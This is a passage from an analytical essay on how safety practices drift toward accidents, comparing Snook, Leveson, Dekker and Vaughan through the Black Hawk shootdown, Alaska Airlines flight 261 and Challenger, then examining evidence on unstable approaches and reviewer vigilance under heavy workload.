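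These shortcuts do no harm on an ordinary day, but when Priya misses a dangerous error, the customers' money depends entirely on Tom. In Snook's terms, the two reviewers have become tightly coupled, but each still works as if their jobs were separate.

The case needs four assumptions:

- **Most changes do not need two full reviews.** If dangerous errors arrived every day, the shortcuts would soon cause obvious trouble.
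- **Neither reviewer can see how carefully the other works.** If they shared a desk, Tom would probably notice that Priya now finishes in ten minutes.
- **Each believes that the other still follows the rule.** If Priya knew that Tom only took a quick look, she would see that her own shortcut raises the share of errors that get through from 5% to 25%, rather than from 1% to 5%.
- **Feedback comes too late.** With one escape every four years, the reviewers may both have settled into the habit long before anything goes wrong.

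This can happen without either of them being lazy, and the arithmetic is the same if one reviewer is an AI system. The company could weaken the false belief with fairly little effort by asking each reviewer to write down what they read. Tom could then concentrate on the parts Priya had skipped, although he might also become less careful with the parts she had read.

### A failure of control

Nancy Leveson, who teaches system safety at MIT, and her colleagues treat the same accident as a failure of control. At each level, from the pilots to the senior commanders, they ask which safety limits people had to enforce, what those people knew, and why they failed to enforce the limits. This approach resembles Rasmussen's view of safety as a feedback problem. Leveson and her colleagues agree with Snook that local practice had moved toward efficiency, but they dispute parts of his explanation.

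According to Leveson and colleagues, Snook attributes the missed handover to a failed computer terminal, which interfered with communication between the two controllers. They object that controllers did not normally hand helicopters over even when they sat next to each other. A working terminal might therefore have changed nothing.

Leveson and colleagues are also more cautious than Snook about why the pilots fired so fast. Snook points to defensive reactions drilled into fighter pilots during training, and to a rare chance of combat in peacetime. The operation's commander told GAO that rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots had contributed. F-16 pilots had scored the operation's only previous kill, and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. Leveson and colleagues think nobody can settle the question. The pilots were facing possible charges of negligent homicide, and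 the explanations they gave a week after the shootdown differed significantly from their first ones.

The more important difference, though, is how much of the accident each theory can explain. Practical drift cannot account for some of the gaps that Leveson and colleagues describe, because those gaps would have remained even if everybody had followed every rule. The F-15s had jam-resistant radios, which the helicopters lacked. The written order told F-15 pilots to switch to an ordinary mode for certain types of aircraft, but the list left out the Black Hawk, so the helicopter crews could not have talked to the fighters even on the right frequency. Nobody had established a handover procedure for helicopters either, so the AWACS crews had been adapting the one for aeroplanes.

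Other gaps came from decisions made openly. The helicopters had official permission to enter the zone before the fighters had searched it, but nobody told the fighter pilots. After the mission changed in 1991, the organisation abolished the post responsible for coordinating the helicopters' headquarters with the Air Force's, and did not replace it. Leveson and colleagues call this asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes while the parts that depend on it stay the same. In the invented company, a manager could cause it by taking a security check off Priya's list and forgetting to tell Tom. Both reviewers could then follow their instructions and still let a dangerous error through.

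The commander's own flying experience hid the gaps from him. He often flew in the helicopters as a passenger and had the impression that the AWACS was monitoring them well. He also flew F-16s, and because the F-16 briefings included the helicopters' schedules, he wrongly assumed that every squadron received them, which gave him false confidence in the whole system. The head of the F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to get the schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet the helicopters. The F-15s did not fly such missions, so their leader had made no similar effort.

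Leveson's approach seems more useful for preventing accidents, because it also covers gaps that arise without anyone breaking a rule. Snook's theory better explains why so many people who could have stopped the attack saw no need to. Someone who has read only Snook might conclude that drift is practically inevitable, whereas Leveson and colleagues want managers to monitor what people actually do and step in before local changes move the work beyond safe limits.

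The operation's managers had an opportunity to do so about a week before the shootdown. F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from the commander's representative on the AWACS to break off an interception. The director of flight operations then told the F-15 squadron's spokesman that the representative's word was final and that pilots must follow the written order. GAO could not confirm that the wingman in the shootdown, who also commanded the squadron, had attended that meeting. On 14 April he and the lead pilot did not report the unknown helicopters to the representative, although the written order required it. The accident board's senior legal adviser said that such reports "may not have been common practice". The representative already knew about the interception, and GAO thought it hard to predict whether a direct call would have changed the outcome. A call might still have given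 him a chance to tell the pilots to wait.

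## How can a series of approved steps end in an accident?

Before the Black Hawk shootdown, people's habits drifted away from the written rules, but the rules themselves can also drift. In Dekker's main example, Alaska Airlines flight 261, the airline repeatedly lengthened the intervals for two maintenance tasks, and its regulator accepted the changes. On 31 January 2000, a worn part in the tail of an MD-83 airliner failed on a flight from Mexico to San Francisco and Seattle. The aeroplane crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board.

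### A nut that wears out

The horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on top of an MD-83's tail, tilts to keep the aeroplane level. A motor turns a long steel screw, the jackscrew, inside a nut made of softer bronze, and this raises or lowers the front of the stabiliser. The nut's threads carry a load of about 5,000 pounds and slowly wear away. In laboratory tests, dry bronze wore about ten times as fast as greased bronze. If the threads fail, no other part can do the nut's job.

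Mechanics therefore had to grease the jackscrew regularly and, less often, measure how far the screw could move inside the nut, which shows how much of the thread has worn away. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the history of the intervals for both tasks in *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean* (2003). The table gives the intervals in flight hours, and a dash means the investigators list no change.

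| Date | Greasing | Wear check |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 (manufacturer's design document) | 300–350 | none |
| 1985 (Alaska Airlines) | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | – |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | – |
| 1994 | 1,600 | – |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

Dekker describes the greasing interval growing from 300 hours to 2,550 and the wear-check interval from 2,500 to 9,550. The final figures are right, but Alaska never used either starting figure. The 300 hours come from a document for the DC-9, the predecessor of the MD-80 series, and the manufacturer's first maintenance plans for airlines already recommended 600 to 900. The 2,500 hours were the time between C checks, which are major inspections, but Alaska's mechanics measured the wear only at every second C check.

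Dekker also gives the greasing interval for 1987 as 1,000 hours, but it was 500. His account therefore omits the only time the airline shortened the interval, as well as the largest single increase, when the interval doubled in 1988. The changes were less smooth than his account of small steps suggests. Even so, the greasing interval grew fivefold in nine years, and the wear-check interval nearly doubled in eleven.

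### Nobody chose 9,550 hours

By 1988 the airline was scheduling its wear checks in months, and in 1996 it extended the interval from 26 months to 30, an increase of 15%. The nut wears only when the aeroplane flies, and the airline's aeroplanes were by then flying about 29% more hours a month than in 1988, so the flying time between checks rose by about half. The manufacturer recommended a check every 30 months or 7,200 flight hours, whichever came first, but the airline used only the 30-month limit. From then on, anyone who added flights to the timetable also increased the flying time between wear checks, probably without knowing it.

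To justify the 1996 extension, the airline reviewed the maintenance histories of five of its roughly 40 MD-80s. The interval between wear checks grew because the interval between C checks did, and nobody considered the wear check separately. The reviewers gave shorter intervals to two other greasing jobs that had a history of trouble, but the jackscrew had no such history. The NTSB objected that the absence of trouble is not a good enough reason to do a critical task less often.

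In 1996 the manufacturer also lengthened its recommended interval for greasing the jackscrew, to 3,600 hours. The group behind the change had not considered the earlier figure of 600 to 900 hours, and the engineers responsible for the design did not know about the change. Alaska then used the new figure to justify extending its own interval to about 2,550 hours, which looked cautious in comparison. An official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, testified that reliability data from the airlines and the manufacturer supported the longer recommendation. This support was partly circular, because the manufacturer based its advice on the airlines' experience and Alaska then relied on that advice.

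The approval rules also controlled each step more closely than the total change. Under its programme, the airline could lengthen the interval between periodic checks by up to 10% without FAA approval if it had data to justify the change. The 10% applied to the current interval rather than the original, so eight 10% extensions in a row would more than double the interval. Alaska's steps were larger, but the rule illustrates how an organisation can control the size of every step and still lose track of the total change.

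### The last wear check

A new jackscrew has between 0.003 and 0.010 inches of play, and the limit is 0.040. On 27 September 1997, at the airline's base in Oakland, a mechanic and an inspector measured exactly 0.040 inches on the aeroplane that later crashed. The paperwork called for a new nut but cited an engineering order for a different model, and the airline did not keep the nut in stock. In a handover note, one night shift used the word "PANIC" about ordering parts and doubted that the aeroplane would leave on Tuesday.

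On 30 September another lead mechanic crossed out the replacement. He reasoned that 0.040 was within the limit, so nobody should have reported a defect, but he ordered a second check to be sure. The second check gave 0.033 five times in a row. The aeroplane left at three in the morning on 2 October, and the shift wrote "so far so good" in its note.

Five matching readings couldn't reveal an error in the tool, because they were all taken with the same one. Investigators concluded that the airline had made its only tool for this job and that the tool did not meet the manufacturer's specifications. The airline disputed that it had made the tool. Similar tools sometimes gave readings up to 0.005 inches too low, and the procedure as a whole could be wrong by as much as 0.030 inches in either direction.

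The inspector at the first check later asked how much further the nut could wear before it was out of limits, with another two years until the next check. A well-greased nut loses about 0.001 inches per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, a nut measured at 0.033 inches would have reached about 0.037 after 3,600 hours, the manufacturer's original wear-check interval, but about 0.043 after 9,550 hours, the airline's longer interval. The limit had not changed, but lengthening the interval made a "within limits" result a weaker assurance that the nut would stay within limits until the next check.

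A reading of 0.043 inches would not have been dangerous in itself, because the FAA believed that the nut could carry normal loads even when worn beyond 0.080 inches. But this nut then wore at an average of 0.012 inches per 1,000 hours, twelve times the expected rate. At a steady pace, it would have passed the limit after about 600 hours, though the real pace was probably uneven. The next check was due in March 2000. If the airline had kept the 7,200-hour interval between checks, its mechanics would have measured the nut about 1,800 hours before the crash.

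Until July 2000, nobody had to record a reading that was within the limit. Mechanics had also checked this nut in 1993 and 1995, and those readings could have shown whether the wear was speeding up. Without them, the people in Oakland could only have worked out an average rate of wear. If the nut started with a typical 0.007 inches of play, it had worn at 1.5 to 1.9 times the expected rate over its 17,699 hours. The mechanic said afterwards that he had never seen so much wear, even on aeroplanes three times as old.

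### Why each step looked reasonable

Like Rasmussen, Dekker thinks that people see savings more clearly than lost safety. An airline that greases a part less often can count the working hours it saves but not the safety it gives up. The aeroplane lands, so the decision seems safe, and people judge the next change against the new interval. In 1994, for example, 1,600 hours was a third longer than the interval then in use, but more than three times the interval of 1987.

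People also stop reporting conditions once they are used to them. The mechanic who last greased the jackscrew told investigators that this work usually took place outdoors in the evening, even in the rain, from the basket of a lift truck. He wore a head lamp, and the openings in the tail were so small that a hand inside blocked the view of the part. Dekker asks why anyone would report this as an incident if it happened every time. Likewise, flying for 9,000 hours without a wear check would have been a serious lapse in 1985, but by 1996 that was the scheduled interval.

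Dekker's most distinctive claim is that the organisations meant to prevent accidents helped to cause this one. Committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines worked out the maintenance guidance over many years, adjusting it as they learned how the aeroplane behaved in service. Their approval made each extension look as if somebody had established that it was safe. In his 2011 book *Drift into Failure*, he lists five features of drift, all of which he finds in this accident:

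- **Scarcity and competition.** The airline had to keep its aeroplanes flying and its costs down.
- **Small steps.** People compared each new interval with the last one.
- **Sensitivity to starting conditions.** Early choices can matter greatly later. The older DC-8 had two jackscrews, but the DC-9 and its successors had one.
- **Unruly technology.** Nuts on the first DC-9s wore much faster than the designers had predicted.
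- **A protective structure that contributes to the failure.** Committees and the regulator accepted the longer intervals.

The first feature is present in almost every business, so it does little to identify the ones in danger. The last is the most useful because it draws attention to the people everyone else assumes are keeping watch.

### Fourteen years without a replacement

In its submission to the investigation, Alaska Airlines pointed out that it had not replaced any jackscrews in its first 14 years of flying MD-80s. Shortly after the crash, it had told reporters that its long greasing interval resulted from "demonstrated reliability", according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska*.

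Even a perfect record over those 14 years could not have shown that the jackscrew was safe enough. For catastrophic failures of aircraft systems, the FAA's guidance aims for a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA did not apply this target to the nut, which it classed as part of the aeroplane's structure, but the target is still a useful comparison. A generous estimate of the airline's flying is 40 MD-80s for 3,800 hours a year, or about 2.1 million flight hours over the whole period. Under a common statistical rule, if no accident happens in *n* hours, the highest accident rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. Here that is 1.4 accidents per million hours, or 1,400 times the FAA's target.

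Most of the record also came from years when mechanics greased the jackscrew more often. When the airline switched to greasing it every eight months in 1996, it had no experience of its own with that interval.

People also can't tell from a good record alone what produced it. Experience with the rest of Alaska's fleet suggests that grease lasted the full eight months when mechanics applied it properly, so the long interval alone probably would not have caused the crash. But with the longer interval, the airline lost its tolerance for mistakes. If a mechanic misses one greasing, the jackscrew goes 1,000 hours without fresh grease on a 500-hour schedule and 5,100 hours on a 2,550-hour schedule. The good record of aeroplanes on which nobody had made this mistake gave no evidence of how much more dangerous it had become.

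Inspections after the crash support this reading. The Seattle Times reported that six of Alaska's 34 aeroplanes had jackscrew problems, while US Airways, which greased just as rarely, had none among 62. Hawaiian Airlines greased every 1,000 hours and had problems with three of its 15. Investigators later found that grit in the grease had caused very fast wear on one of Hawaiian's aeroplanes. How often airlines greased the jackscrews evidently mattered less than how well they did it, at least for wear that a single inspection could find.

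However, Dekker makes the danger sound harder to see than it was. In 1984 the manufacturer wrote to airlines about three jackscrews with badly worn nuts, blamed poor greasing, and stressed its recommended greasing interval of 600 hours. It repeated this advice in 1991. Alaska's maintenance department received the second letter, and three years later the airline extended its interval to 1,600 hours. The FAA's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261, N963AS* also lists earlier problems on related aeroplanes, including a DC-8 whose nut had lost all its threads in 1997. It concludes that people knew how critical the nut was but gave its maintenance no special emphasis.

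### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB named insufficient greasing as the cause of the wear. It listed both extended intervals, the FAA's approval of them and the lack of a fail-safe design as contributing factors. Investigators found no usable grease on the part of the recovered screw that moves through the nut, although only four months had passed since the last scheduled greasing. The mechanic responsible thought the job took about an hour, while Boeing put it at 4.5 person-hours. He couldn't remember checking whether grease was coming out of the top of the nut, which would have shown that it was getting through. The amount of wear suggests that mechanics had missed or botched earlier greasings too.

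The investigators also strongly criticised the FAA's oversight. The agency had changed its inspection system in 1998, and its former chief maintenance inspector for the airline testified that afterwards "nobody was out there looking at the carrier." In November 1999, eleven weeks before the crash, a supervisor in the FAA's Seattle office who did not know about the jackscrew warned his superiors in writing that a shortage of inspectors was raising the risk of an accident at Alaska Airlines.

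John Goglia, a board member, wrote that "this is a maintenance accident" and that it could not have happened if any of the managers, mechanics, inspectors or regulators responsible had done their job conscientiously. The other three members agreed with his statement.

Dekker objects that such a list of failures doesn't explain why the people involved saw nothing wrong. His criticism is fair, because a company that only tells its staff to be more conscientious will leave the schedule, the panels and the missing records as they were. But he is too generous to this airline when he describes normal people doing normal work in a normal organisation. It had switched to a new grease without several of the signatures its own procedures required. After the crash, FAA inspectors found that staff were not following company procedures, and that three senior posts required by law, including director of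 safety, were not filled full-time. The investigators did not find that any of this caused the crash.

The hour-long greasing looks more like Snook's practical drift than Dekker's drift into failure, because the work fell short of the written procedure. By then, the official changes had left less margin for a poor greasing. Another mechanic, responsible for greasing the same jackscrew in 1997, told investigators that the job took a couple of hours and that he always used more grease than needed. The two accounts show that mechanics worked differently, but they don't show whether greasing at the airline had worsened over the years or had always been uneven.

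Alaska Airlines gave a third explanation. It insisted that its mechanics had greased the jackscrew. It blamed the new grease for corroding the nut, and the official wear check for failing to reveal the damage. It noted that six jackscrews had failed wear checks, starting 18 months after it switched greases, and cited laboratory tests in which the new grease led to three to ten times as much wear as the old one. The NTSB's tests found less wear with the new grease. The NTSB's explanation also fits the fleet better, because all 34 of Alaska's MD-80s had switched but only three had nuts that wore unusually fast. The airline also had a strong reason to blame a product, because it was facing lawsuits and a criminal investigation.

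The airline was right, though, that the wear check was unreliable, and the NTSB agreed. The airline also pointed out that the manufacturer had monitored airlines' C-check intervals around the world without objecting to Alaska's, and could have set a wear-check interval that airlines were not free to change. This does not excuse the airline, but it supports Dekker's point about protective structures, since each organisation could be reassured when another did not object.

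### The warning that engineers learned to accept

Nobody at Alaska Airlines was tracking the wear on the nut, but NASA engineers spent years studying the damage that eventually destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings, something the design did not allow for. They ran tests, concluded that a ring would still seal with considerably more damage, and classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. Erosion happened again on later flights, sometimes more severely, and they came to accept that too.

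In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's boosters argued against launching in unusually cold weather, but managers overruled them. A booster joint failed to seal, and all seven astronauts died. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argues that managers and engineers had largely followed NASA's procedures, and through them had gradually come to treat a warning sign as an expected result. She calls this the normalization of deviance, and rejects the explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to stay on schedule.

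The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster, attacked the reasoning for this acceptance. Some officials had argued that the ring had a safety factor of three because the erosion went only a third of the way to the point of failure. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that NASA did not understand the joint. The bronze nut's designers, however, expected it to wear, and the warning sign was the speed of the wear, which nobody could see from a single reading. Vaughan's theory therefore fits flight 261 less well than Challenger, except perhaps for the three days in Oakland in which a reported defect became an acceptable reading.

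### The four accounts side by side

| Account | What moves | What drives it | Who could have seen it | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen: migration | Everyday work, toward the boundary of safe performance | Pressure to save money and effort | Someone who knew what several departments were doing at once | Repeated measurements of the margin |
| Snook: practical drift | Local practice, away from written procedure | Rules that seem pointless on most days | Someone who watched the daily work of more than one unit | Observations of the work on several dates, compared with the rules |
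| Dekker: drift into failure | The organisation's standards, including the written ones | Scarcity and competition, with savings easier to see than lost safety | Someone who compared each new standard with the first one | Old versions of the standards, the reasons for each change, and a measure of the margin |
| Vaughan: normalization of deviance | What people take a warning sign to mean | Repeated success despite the sign, and official procedures for accepting it | The experts who studied the sign, or an outsider who read their files | Records in which people judge the same problem less and less serious |

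One accident can fit several of these accounts, and Dekker openly borrows from the other three. But the differences matter for detecting drift. An auditor who compares the work with the current rules may find practical drift but will miss a change in the rules themselves. At Alaska Airlines in late 1999, such an auditor would have found a record of the last greasing and a wear check that was not yet due. An auditor with the 1987 schedule would have seen that the greasing interval had grown fivefold, but could not have told whether this was dangerous. US Airways used the same interval, and its jackscrews were in good condition.

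Only a measurement of the nut could have settled that, and it would have been useful whichever account was right, provided it came in time. Most of the wear happened after the 1997 check, so even a complete record of the earlier readings might not have prevented the crash of flight 261 unless it had led somebody to replace the nut or check it again sooner.

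## Is drift a cause of accidents, or a pattern seen only afterwards?

Rasmussen, Snook, Dekker and Vaughan mainly started from a disaster and studied the years before it. They may be right about those disasters, but this approach doesn't show whether drift makes accidents more likely. Most workplaces have shortcuts, tight budgets and rules that nobody follows exactly, and most of them have never had a disaster.

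### Investigators visit only the failures

An investigator who studies only accidents may find drift before every one of them, but learns nothing about organisations that drifted just as far without an accident. US Airways, for example, greased its jackscrews as rarely as Alaska Airlines did before its accident, and found nothing wrong with them.

In the random walk, if workplaces start with a margin of 100 units and lose an average of 1 unit a week to pressure, about 59% reach the boundary within 100 weeks. Without the pressure, about 5% still reach it in that time by chance.

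Suppose an investigator visits only workplaces that first reached the boundary in week 100. In each, the margin fell from 100 to zero, and these histories are statistically the same with or without the pressure. (Constant pressure multiplies the probability of each possible history by a factor that depends only on how far the margin fell and how long it took, and both are the same for all these workplaces.) The evidence of pressure is the difference between the failure rates of 5% and 59%, which nobody can measure without counting the workplaces that did not fail.

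Investigators find budgets, memos and testimony about why people made each change. A good case study can therefore show that cost pressure changed how people worked in one organisation, but not how often such changes end in an accident.

Marcus and Nichols tried to study drift without starting from accidents. They reviewed data on 74 American nuclear plants from 1980 to 1985, including what the regulator calls significant events, such as unplanned releases of radioactivity or the degradation of important safety equipment. When a plant's owner earned low returns in one period, the plant tended to have more of these events in the next. Because the result could have come out the other way, it is better evidence for Rasmussen's cost pressure than another disaster would be. But Marcus and Nichols warn that the analysis had many variables for so few plants. They also used the events as their measure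 of drift, and no American plant had a major accident in those years, so the data can't show whether drift leads to accidents.

The industry also moved back from the boundary. As plants spent more on operations and maintenance from 1985 to 1988, significant events declined. Marcus and Nichols think a drifting organisation can have an accident, settle closer to the boundary, return to where it began, or end up safer than before. Accident investigators see only the first of these outcomes.

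### How hindsight straightens the path

After an accident, people know which changes mattered, and this can make scattered changes look like movement in one direction. Suppose a hospital ward makes 40 small changes to its routines in ten years, and half happen to make the work safer and half riskier. Then a child dies, and investigators ask what contributed to the death. They may find as many as 20 changes, all of which made the work riskier, and their report will leave out the 20 that made it safer.

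Leveson points out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that investigators also choose how far back to trace an accident and how to connect one event with the next. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. A pilot typed R into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aeroplane turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for the error, from a pilot in a hurry to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Someone looking for drift could probably find it in several of them.

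Yet Leveson describes the Bhopal disaster much as Rasmussen does. Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce. She concludes that if a worker had not left out a safety disk while washing a pipe, something else would have triggered the accident. Her short account lists only changes that made the plant more dangerous, so a reader can't weigh them against any changes that made it safer.

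The best protection against hindsight is a record that people made before the accident, for some other purpose. Alaska Airlines' old schedules, for example, contain the one reduction that Dekker left out. Schaap's *In Search of a Method* (2022) proposes starting the analysis before there is any accident to explain. The analyst first lists all the changes in a chosen process, with the reason for each and its effect. A complete list has to include the changes that widened the safety margin.

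### Can the theory be wrong?

Dekker writes that in very safe industries accidents follow normal work rather than incidents. Marcus and Nichols instead treat more incidents as the sign of drift. Each view may suit its own industry. But a consultant who can choose between them after seeing the data can diagnose drift in any company, by reading many incidents as a warning and few as evidence that the drift is hidden.

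*Drift into failure* has drawn blunt criticism for this sort of vagueness. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) dismisses it as a "mystifying construct" that disregards, among other things, the principles of engineering design. In *The diversity of systemic safety drift*, Rosness (2016) worries more practically that the word "drift" triggers stereotyped responses, such as another demand for better change management.

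Rosness examined five investigation reports on Norwegian railway accidents and incidents and identified four ways in which infrastructure can contribute to drift. For example, when equipment breaks down or needs maintenance, a railway may switch to a more basic way of running trains, with fewer technical barriers and more reliance on people. This is easier to test than drift in general, because a railway could compare errors on days with and without maintenance work and might find no difference. However, Rosness's evidence still comes from cases in which something had gone wrong.

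Rasmussen's theory is also testable if stated precisely enough. It implies that safety margins shrink faster where there is more pressure to save money and effort. If hospitals with comfortable budgets and enough nurses abandoned their double-checks as quickly as overstretched ones, that would be evidence against the theory.

### Departures that keep work safe

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, would question whether departures from procedure are a bad sign. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) argue in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* that work usually goes well because people keep adjusting it to conditions that the rules do not cover. Such adjustments also sometimes contribute to accidents. Investigators who find that people departed from procedure on the day of a disaster would therefore probably have found the same on a day without an accident.

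Jonassen and Hollnagel (2019) studied teams that handle anchors offshore. They found that a balance between structure and flexibility contributed most prominently to good operations. The teams accepted that work should stop if it threatened safety, which in practice gave them licence to intervene and adapt. But research that concentrates on good operations, like research on disasters, offers little comparison with cases that turned out differently. Teams whose operations went badly may have been just as flexible.

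Adaptation can also have drawbacks that managers don't see. For *The dark knights*, researchers held focus groups with a European airline's pilots, its safety department and its regulator. They concluded that the airline depended on pilots' ability to cope in ways that people higher up did not recognise, and that this made the system brittle.

Kenneth Pettersen Gould and Paul Schulman have tried to distinguish useful adaptation from drift in practice. In *Standardization of Safety and the Risk of Reliability Drift*, Pettersen, Schulman and Engen (2016) define reliability drift as evolving adaptations that endanger an operation's continued reliability. By this definition, a new rule might cause drift, and people can break a rule without drifting. They studied a Norwegian airline that flies to isolated coastal communities. It operates with smaller safety margins and more pilot discretion than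 other airlines would accept, but its record is comparable to theirs. They argue that common European standards could make the airline less reliable by undermining the way it had learned to manage those conditions.

Pettersen Gould (2019), in *Precursor Resilience in Practice*, describes how the airline controlled its pilots' adaptations. It served 26 airports with runways of only 800 to 1,500 metres. A monitoring group analysed data from every take-off and landing and noticed many unstable approaches and excessively steep turns. None was serious by itself, but at three airports they formed a pattern. Pilots were repeatedly adapting to aircraft that had become bigger and faster than the airports were designed for. The airline took its analysis to the airports' owner and the aviation authority, who agreed on the problem. After investments in new technology and changes to procedures, these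 incidents fell by 26% to 40%.

Pettersen Gould focuses on whether operations stay within a known range of conditions, and whether the organisation notices and responds when they leave it. A pilot's clever solution at one airport can be harmless by itself but still be part of a harmful pattern.

This seems a better criterion than obedience to the rules, but the evidence comes from one airline, which also helped to define what counted as acceptable. The three airports attracted attention because their figures were high, and unusually high figures often fall without any intervention. Pettersen Gould does not compare them with similar airports that made no changes.

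### Landing from an unstable approach

Unstable approaches are common enough to allow a fairer test. An approach is stable when the aeroplane is on the right path, at the right speed and set up to land. Under Flight Safety Foundation guidelines, crews should immediately abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around, if the approach becomes unstable below 1,000 feet when they are relying on instruments, or below 500 feet in good visibility.

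Crews rarely go around when an approach is unstable. Blajev and Curtis (2017) report in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable, and that crews continue to a landing in 95% to 97% of those.

Accident figures alone can't show whether this is dangerous. A Flight Safety Foundation task force found that unstable approaches were a causal factor in 66% of 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing. If 66% of uneventful approaches were also unstable, that figure would be no reason to worry about unstable approaches. A fair test has to count the same departure from procedure both in flights that ended badly and in flights that did not.

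Both counts exist for runway excursions, in which an aeroplane runs off the end or side of the runway. According to Flight Safety Foundation slides, 48% of excursions followed unstable approaches and 52% followed stable ones. The table combines these figures with the 4% rate of unstable approaches, on the assumption that crews go around in 3% of those.

| Type of approach | Landings per 1,000 approaches | Share of runway excursions |
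|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 39 | 48% |
| Stable | 960 | 52% |

A landing from an unstable approach is therefore about 23 times as likely to end in an excursion as one from a stable approach: (48 ÷ 39) ÷ (52 ÷ 960). The figures come from different studies, and airlines that monitor their flights may have fewer unstable approaches than airlines that have accidents. But even if 10% of approaches were unstable, the ratio would be about eight.

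Unstable approaches are more strongly associated with overruns than with veer-offs. In *Go Around Decision Making*, Curtis counts 243 overruns (off the end of the runway) and 277 veer-offs (off the side). Stable approaches preceded 37% of the overruns and 66% of the veer-offs. By the same arithmetic, landing from an unstable approach is associated with about 42 times the risk of an overrun, but only 13 times the risk of a veer-off, compared with a stable one. An aeroplane that arrives too high or too fast uses more runway, so one would expect this difference if unstable approaches cause some of the accidents.

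They can't cause the whole difference, though, because bad weather can both upset an approach and make the landing harder. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Unstabilised approaches* notes that abnormal weather, including turbulence and shifting winds, often causes such deviations. A better study would compare flights in similar weather, on similar runways, with approaches that were unstable to a similar degree.

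It would also have to compare crews who continued with crews who went around, because going around has its own dangers. Pilots reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. If every crew obeyed the rule, go-arounds from unstable approaches would rise from about 1.2 to 40 per 1,000 approaches, and at the reported rate four of those 40 would be potentially hazardous. Most of these outcomes are presumably much less serious than running off a runway, so we can't simply subtract one risk from the other.

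The Foundation judged that crews could have avoided 83% of excursions by going around. That judgement relies on hindsight, since crews could avoid almost any landing accident if they knew beforehand that they should not land. In the 52% of excursions that followed a stable approach, the flight became unstable only during the landing, so a check at 500 or 1,000 feet would not have caught the problem.

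Pilots are unlikely to learn the size of the risk from experience. If one landing in a million ends in an excursion, crews make roughly 80,000 landings from unstable approaches for every one that goes wrong. Many pilots regard the criteria as unrealistic, and they may be right. Blajev and Curtis acknowledged that the Foundation's guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk, and proposed new guidelines for airlines to try out.

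Some of the departures may therefore be sensible and others reckless, and a single count doesn't distinguish them. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 4* (2022) suggests a finer measure. In one of its examples, a speed more than 5 knots below the reference landing speed is critical, and more than 10 knots below is hazardous. Even a hazardous state leads to an accident only under further conditions.

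The figures also don't show drift, which requires a change in practice. Blajev and Curtis write that noncompliance "has been steady for many years". Crews may have drifted away from the rule before anyone measured compliance, or the rule may never have matched the way they flew.

Flight Safety Foundation figures for business jets show how often approaches were unstable, but not what the crews did next. The rate was 4.7% in operators' first year in a monitoring programme, then 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.6% and 2.6% in the next four. It fell over the five years as a whole, although the operators who stayed longest may have been the more careful ones. Someone who saw only the second, third and fourth years could easily have concluded that standards were slipping.

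### What would count against drift

Anyone who suspects drift in a particular organisation should decide in advance which findings would change their mind. A lack of accidents is not enough. Lofquist, drawing on a three-year study of Norway's air navigation service, argues that "measuring nothing happening over time" does not capture the true state of a very safe system. More useful evidence against drift would include the following:

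- Repeated measurements stay level or wander in both directions. On the invented ward, for example, the second nurses catch as many planted errors as they did three years ago.
- Most of the change happened in one step, or somebody chose the end point and checked what it did to safety.
- A complete list of changes, which people compiled without knowing how things turned out, contains about as much that widened the margin as narrowed it.
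- The teams that depart furthest from the procedure let through no more dangerous errors than similar teams that follow it, in a sample large enough to reveal a difference.

An organisation can also drift and then have an accident for another reason. To blame the drift, investigators need reason to think the original practice would have prevented the accident or made it less likely. For example, following the written orders would not have closed the radio gap in northern Iraq.

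## Do people check less carefully when there is more to check?

If Rasmussen was right, people with too much work look for ways to save effort, and an easy way is to be less careful with checks that rarely find anything. Researchers tested versions of this idea in hospitals and laboratories long before there was much AI-written code to review. They often found that people became less careful, though the effect ranged from large to almost none, and one well-known result disappeared when the same researchers ran a larger study.

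Suppose the second nurse on the invented ward suddenly has three times as many syringes to check. She might miss more errors for four different reasons, which people often lump together as "fatigue":

| Mechanism | What happens on the ward | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Less time per item | She has two minutes for each syringe instead of six | More nurses or fewer syringes |
| Fatigue | By the eleventh hour she can't concentrate | Rest |
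| Learning that most items are fine | The last 500 syringes were right, so she puts off the next check or skips it | Sending her fewer syringes that don't need a check |
| Expecting errors to be rare | She looks, but a slightly odd reading no longer seems odd enough to query | Changing what she expects to find |

Lack of time and fatigue follow directly from the amount of work, while learning and expectation depend on the proportion of the work that is faulty. If one syringe in twenty is still wrong after the workload increases, errors are no rarer and the nurse has no new reason to relax. Learning and expectation overlap, since people mostly learn from experience that errors are rare. But a nurse who no longer bothers to look needs a different remedy from one who looks and explains away what she sees.

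### Running out of time

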